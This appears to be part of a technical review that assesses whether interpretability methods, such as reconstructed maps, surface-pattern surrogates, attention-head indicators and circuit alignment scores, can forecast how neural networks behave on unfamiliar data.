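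In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested transformers that had learned to give turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan. Nearly all the turns the models proposed were legal. The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by the routes a model generated. This map contained streets that do not exist, some of them physically impossible.

They then forced the models to take detours by sometimes replacing a model's chosen turn with another legal one. For a model trained on shortest routes, replacing about 1% of turns reduced the share of valid routes from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. A model trained on random journeys did much better, although its reconstructed map also contained false streets. So a faulty map was a reason to test a model on detours, but it was not enough to predict how badly that model would do.

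### Surrogates limited to surface patterns

Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023), in *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization*, used surrogates to check whether a network had learned only shallow patterns. They took BioBERT, a network pretrained on biomedical text, and trained it further to decide whether an abstract reports that one of two named proteins phosphorylates the other (adds a phosphate group to it).

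Their simpler surrogate used only the most common words for each answer. The other, a decision tree with at most four levels, received the simpler surrogate's prediction and some crude measurements of the text, including the share taken up by each protein's name, the length of the shortest passage containing both names and a trigger word such as "binds", and the share of sentences that mention both proteins.

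They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Correcting for chance agreement matters when one answer is rare. BioBERT answered "yes" for only 24 of the 352 test examples. A surrogate that always answered "no" would agree with BioBERT 93% of the time, but its κ would be 0.

| Labels to be matched | Words only | Tree with surface patterns |
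|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, test set | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| BioBERT's predictions, test set | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| BioBERT's confident predictions, new abstracts | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Elangovan and colleagues reason that if a surrogate limited to surface patterns can reproduce a network with high fidelity, there is no evidence that the network has learned anything more. This is a reasonable claim about missing evidence, but it does not establish that the network uses those patterns. A network that understood every sentence would also agree with the tree wherever the patterns happened to give the right answer. A network that always gave the correct label would have a κ of 0.55 with the tree (first row of the table), and BioBERT resembled the tree more closely than that.

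The difference between 0.55 and 0.73 may be partly luck. Elangovan and colleagues appear to have measured each tree's agreement on the same examples they fitted it to, and a tree with up to 16 leaves can match 24 positive predictions partly by chance. On the new abstracts, word counts alone gave a κ of 0.77, so the surface measurements added little there. Confident predictions may also be easier to reproduce than uncertain ones.

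BioBERT did perform badly on new abstracts. When experts checked 30 of its confident "yes" predictions, six were correct (20%), compared with 62.5% of its "yes" predictions on the test set. Reliance on surface patterns would explain this drop, but so might the relationship being rarer in the new abstracts. If BioBERT was right on 15 of its 24 "yes" predictions in the test set, it found 34% of the real relationships and wrongly flagged 2.9% of the other examples. If about 2% of the protein pairs in the new abstracts had the relationship, compared with 12.5% in the test set, the same rates would make only 20% of its "yes" predictions correct. Rarity may not be the whole explanation, since confident predictions should have been more reliable than average.

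The experts' result had also been published in 2022, before the surrogate study, so the surrogate offered an explanation of a known failure rather than a forecast. A researcher could make a forecast by using the tree to predict which answers would change if the two proteins were moved further apart without altering the meaning. Elangovan and colleagues propose a similar test, in which a model gets credit for an example only if it also gets a slightly altered version right.

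The surrogates were much less informative on two other tasks. For relationships between chemicals and proteins, the tree's agreement (κ) was 0.48 with the correct labels and 0.51 with the network's predictions. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 0.33 and 0.34. Elangovan and colleagues point out that the large networks could still be using thousands of rare patterns that a small surrogate would miss.

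### Two rules that agree on familiar data

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, made forecasting their main goal. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of round brackets. Two rules were consistent with all the training strings:

- Equal count: accept a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- Nested: accept it only if, in addition, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point when reading from the left.

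For example, ( ) satisfies both rules, and ) satisfies neither. The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 strings such as ) (, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not nested. A network that follows the equal-count rule accepts all of these strings, and one that follows the nested rule rejects them all.

Li and colleagues trained networks with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads (separate attention mechanisms) per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). For each of the 18 combinations, they trained 15 networks with different starting weights and data orders. All 270 networks scored at least 99% on held-out strings of the kind seen in training.

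On the new strings, 66 networks accepted everything and only three rejected everything, while 28 rejected at least 90%. A further 18 accepted almost exactly those strings that began with an opening bracket. They could not have used this rule on familiar strings, because it wrongly accepts about half of the strings that should be rejected. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar data.

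### Forecasting from attention

The forecast relies on how attention heads behave at the end of a familiar string, where the network gives its answer. A bracket is a violation if the string up to and including it has more closing brackets than opening ones. In ())(, only the third bracket is a violation. A head tracks violations on a string if a single cut-off separates its weights on the violations from its weights on all the other brackets. In this example, a head with weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 on the four brackets tracks violations, and so does a head that gives the third bracket less weight than any of the others.

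Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of bracket. They expected networks with at least one such head to follow the nested rule, because the equal-count rule ignores violations.

Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the new strings. Of all the networks that rejected more than half, 68% had such a head. The 96% overstates how well the heads predict this behaviour, because two-layer networks tended towards the nested rule anyway.

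A harder test is whether the heads help predict the behaviour of networks not used to fit the predictor. The table gives each method's AUC (0.5 is chance) for identifying the nested-rule networks.

| Information used | Random split of networks | Unseen training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

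With a random split, someone who knew only the training settings would have made better forecasts than someone who had examined the attention heads. One reason is that single-layer networks never learned the nested rule, and a forecaster can identify those networks from their depth alone.

For the last column, Li and colleagues held out all 30 networks with a particular depth and weight decay, and repeated this for the six combinations in which some networks followed the nested rule and others didn't. The training settings could hardly do better than chance here, because the networks in each group differed only in width and random seed. The 0.73 is therefore the best evidence that hierarchical heads provide information that the settings do not. The score is moderate. Given two networks from the same group, only one of which followed the nested rule, the method would rank them correctly about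 three times in four.

A statistical model combined the five general statistics into a forecast at least as good as the one based on the hierarchical heads. These statistics include the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string, and calculating them requires no knowledge of nesting. So the internal measurements helped, but the hierarchical heads were no better for having a clear meaning.

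Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. In "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", the first auxiliary verb ("does") is also the main clause's auxiliary, so moving either to the front gives the same correct question. The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the first auxiliary gives the incorrect "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives the correct "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

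In this case the indicator was a head in the first three layers that gave the main auxiliary more than 20% of its attention in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 59 networks with such a head, 76% (about 45) mostly followed the main-clause rule. The published figures imply that about eight of the 20 networks without one did too. Guessing "main-clause rule" for every network would have been right about 67% of the time, so 76% for networks with the head is only a modest improvement. The networks differed only in their random seeds, so training settings could not have helped predict which rule each one followed.

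### A pattern that predicts a rule without carrying it out

Li and colleagues replaced every attention head's weights with equal weights to check whether the bracket networks used their hierarchical heads. If the heads carried out the nested rule, this change should make the networks follow it less often on the new strings.

The effect of changing the heads depended on their type. Networks with heads that always give more attention to violations became worse at following the nested rule. Other heads switch, favouring violations when the whole string has more closing than opening brackets and favouring the remaining brackets otherwise. Networks with these switching heads became better at following the nested rule, even though having such a head was a sign that a network would follow it. Changing one head at a time gave similar but weaker results.

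These results are for heads grouped by their behaviour on the new strings, but the forecast uses their behaviour on familiar ones. The two can differ: of the heads that switched when given familiar strings, a quarter consistently favoured violations on the new ones. When Li and colleagues grouped the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, equalising attention tended to reduce nested-rule behaviour for both types. This weakens the evidence that a predictive pattern can work against the rule it predicts.

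In the English networks, disabling the heads that helped predict whether a network would use the main-clause rule changed the rule's use by less than one percentage point on average, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. Other components may have taken over, or the heads may have been a by-product of learning the rule. In either case, the heads were somewhat predictive of a network's behaviour but not necessary for it.

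Testing components on familiar data would also have been misleading for the bracket networks, because a component can seem unimportant on such data and still affect how the network treats new data. Equalising attention reduced their accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and this effect was only weakly correlated (0.24) with the effect on new strings.

### Comparing circuits between domains

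Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, tried to rank image classifiers by their accuracy on a new visual style. The main dataset, PACS, contains seven kinds of object in four styles, or domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. The researchers trained each network on three domains and tested it on the fourth.

Their score compares the circuits a network uses for the same class in different domains. To find the circuit for dogs in photographs, they switch off one unit at a time and measure the change in the network's output for "dog". They keep the units with the largest effects in each layer, and connect two units if switching off one changes the other's activity by more than a set amount. A graph kernel then measures how similar two of the resulting graphs are, from 0 to 1.

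Let S_ij be the similarity between the circuit for class i in one domain and the circuit for class j in another. With c classes, the circuit alignment score (CAS) is

CAS = (1/c)·Σ_i S_ii − (1/(c(c − 1)))·Σ_(i≠j) S_ij

The first term is high when each class keeps the same circuit in both domains, and the second is high when different classes use similar circuits. Suppose the two dog circuits have a similarity of 0.8, the two horse circuits 0.6, and the two dog–horse pairs 0.3 and 0.1. CAS is then 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. For each network, Banerjee and colleagues average CAS over all pairs of training domains.

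This method requires considerably more than the network's weights, although they describe it as prediction from the weights alone. They insert small trainable modules into a pretrained network, train these on the source domains, and find the circuits using labelled images of every class from at least two domains. The method's main practical advantage is that the score does not use images from the new domain.

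### How well the circuit score ranked networks

The comparison covered 48 networks, made by combining four architectures, four training methods and three forms of regularisation. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation with accuracy in the new domain. Office-Home and DomainNet are larger collections, with 65 and 345 classes.

| Predictor | Data from the new domain | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
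|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | None | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on held-out source images | None | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Agreement between networks | Unlabelled images | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| CKA (similarity of activity) | None | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Path norm | None | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Spectral complexity | None | −0.19 | −0.15 | −0.16 |

CAS also did better than every baseline on each target domain that Banerjee and colleagues report separately. On PACS, its lead was largest for sketches, where it scored 0.83 and the next best method scored 0.61. Another circuit-based method, CSS, did better than CAS on PACS when both were applied only to vision transformers (0.98 against 0.91), but it needs out-of-distribution validation data, which CAS does not require.

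On PACS, two circuits for the same network and domain, found from separate samples of images, had an average dissimilarity of about 0.10. The average between domains was about 0.50, so the circuits were not just noise.

Banerjee and colleagues did not compare CAS with a baseline that uses only the training settings, which did best in Li and colleagues' random split. They report that networks with the same training method clustered together. Ordinary training gave low CAS and low accuracy, while invariant risk minimisation gave high values of both. Much of the overall ranking could therefore reflect differences between training methods. CAS also ranked networks well when either the training method or the architecture was fixed, with correlations from 0.89 to 0.96, but the other still varied. The study did not test whether CAS can rank networks that differ only in their random seeds.

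Another concern is that labels from the new domains may have influenced how many units were kept in each circuit. The main results use 30 units per layer for PACS, 60 for Office-Home and 164 for DomainNet. These sizes also gave the highest correlation with accuracy in the new domains, which can't be measured without labels. Banerjee and colleagues give a separate reason for choosing them: classification accuracy levels off at about the same sizes. On DomainNet, keeping 40 units would have reduced the correlation from 0.79 to 0.70, which is still better than the 0.62 from source accuracy.

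It is also unclear which accuracies the score was compared with. The paper describes testing each network on the domain left out of its training, but according to a footnote, the true accuracies come from the repository of DomainBed, an existing benchmark. If they came from other training runs, the ranking would apply to types of network, not to the individual networks whose circuits were measured.

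### What the proofs establish

Banerjee and colleagues prove that CAS rankings become more reliable as the number of domains grows. Take two networks whose true average scores differ by m, and let σ be the standard deviation of that difference between domains. With M randomly sampled domains, the probability of ranking the two in the wrong order by CAS is at most

σ²/(M·m²)

If σ equals m, three domains give a limit of 33%. The theorem assumes that the domains are independent random samples. That assumption is hard to defend when the domains are photographs, paintings and cartoons chosen for a benchmark.

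More importantly, the theorem concerns the order of the networks' true CAS values, not their accuracies. Banerjee and colleagues connect the two by assuming that a more accurate network always has a higher true CAS. If this is true, ranking networks by CAS will eventually rank them by accuracy, but whether it is true is the main question about the method. The researchers acknowledge that they have not proved the assumption and that it holds only approximately in their experiments.

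They also claim to prove that measures of activation similarity, such as CKA, cannot distinguish robust networks from non-robust ones. These measures compare patterns of activity inside networks, not the connections between units. The proof reroutes each circuit in a set through different units so that it still computes the same function on the source data. The compared activity stays the same, so the measure gives the same value even though the graphs differ.

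However, the proof defines "non-robust" as having a low graph similarity, and never compares accuracy in a new domain. Suppose we split a hidden unit into two identical copies and halve the outgoing weights of each. The graph changes, but the network gives the same output for every input, so its accuracy in every domain is unchanged. A measure that ignored this change would predict accuracy just as well.

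Banerjee and colleagues treat rerouting differently in another theorem, where they argue that a network with perfect accuracy in all domains must use equivalent circuits for the same class, apart from "functionally redundant rerouting". So a network can reroute and still be perfectly robust. The theorem also relies on a graph kernel that respects functional equivalence. If that kernel treats rerouted circuits as equivalent, the example in the proof about activation similarity no longer counts as non-robust.

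Two networks could still have the same activity on source data but different accuracy on new data. But the circuits in CAS also come from source images, so they too can miss parts of a network that matter only in the new domain. The poor results for CKA and similar measures may have another cause, since researchers normally use them to compare responses to the same inputs, and the source domains contain different images.

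### What each forecast fixed in advance

The studies differ in how much the researchers had decided before they saw the network's behaviour on new data.

| Method | Fixed in advance | Labels from new data | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton extraction | The search procedure | A known rule to judge each string | Artificial languages |
| Reconstructed street map | No rule linking map errors to failure rates | None for the map | Directions in one city |
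| Surface-pattern surrogate | No forecast, as the failure was already known | None for fitting | One biomedical relationship, with weak results on two other tasks |
| Attention patterns | A simple rule, and statistics fitted on other networks | None for new networks, once the predictor is fitted | Brackets and simple English questions |
| Circuit alignment | The formula, but perhaps not the circuit size | None for the score | Three image benchmarks |

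Only the attention and circuit studies test a forecasting rule on many networks. The attention study has better controls, since it fits its statistical predictors on one set of networks and tests them on another, and compares the forecasts with ones based on the training settings alone. The circuit study uses more realistic data and much larger networks, but its score gives only a ranking.

Neither study shows that its method works on large language models. Li and colleagues expect individual attention heads to matter less in larger models, and useful patterns to be harder to find when nobody knows the possible rules beforehand. The second problem already arose in the bracket task. The 18 networks that judged strings by their first bracket had no hierarchical heads, so a forecaster choosing between the two intended rules would have wrongly predicted equal count for all of them.
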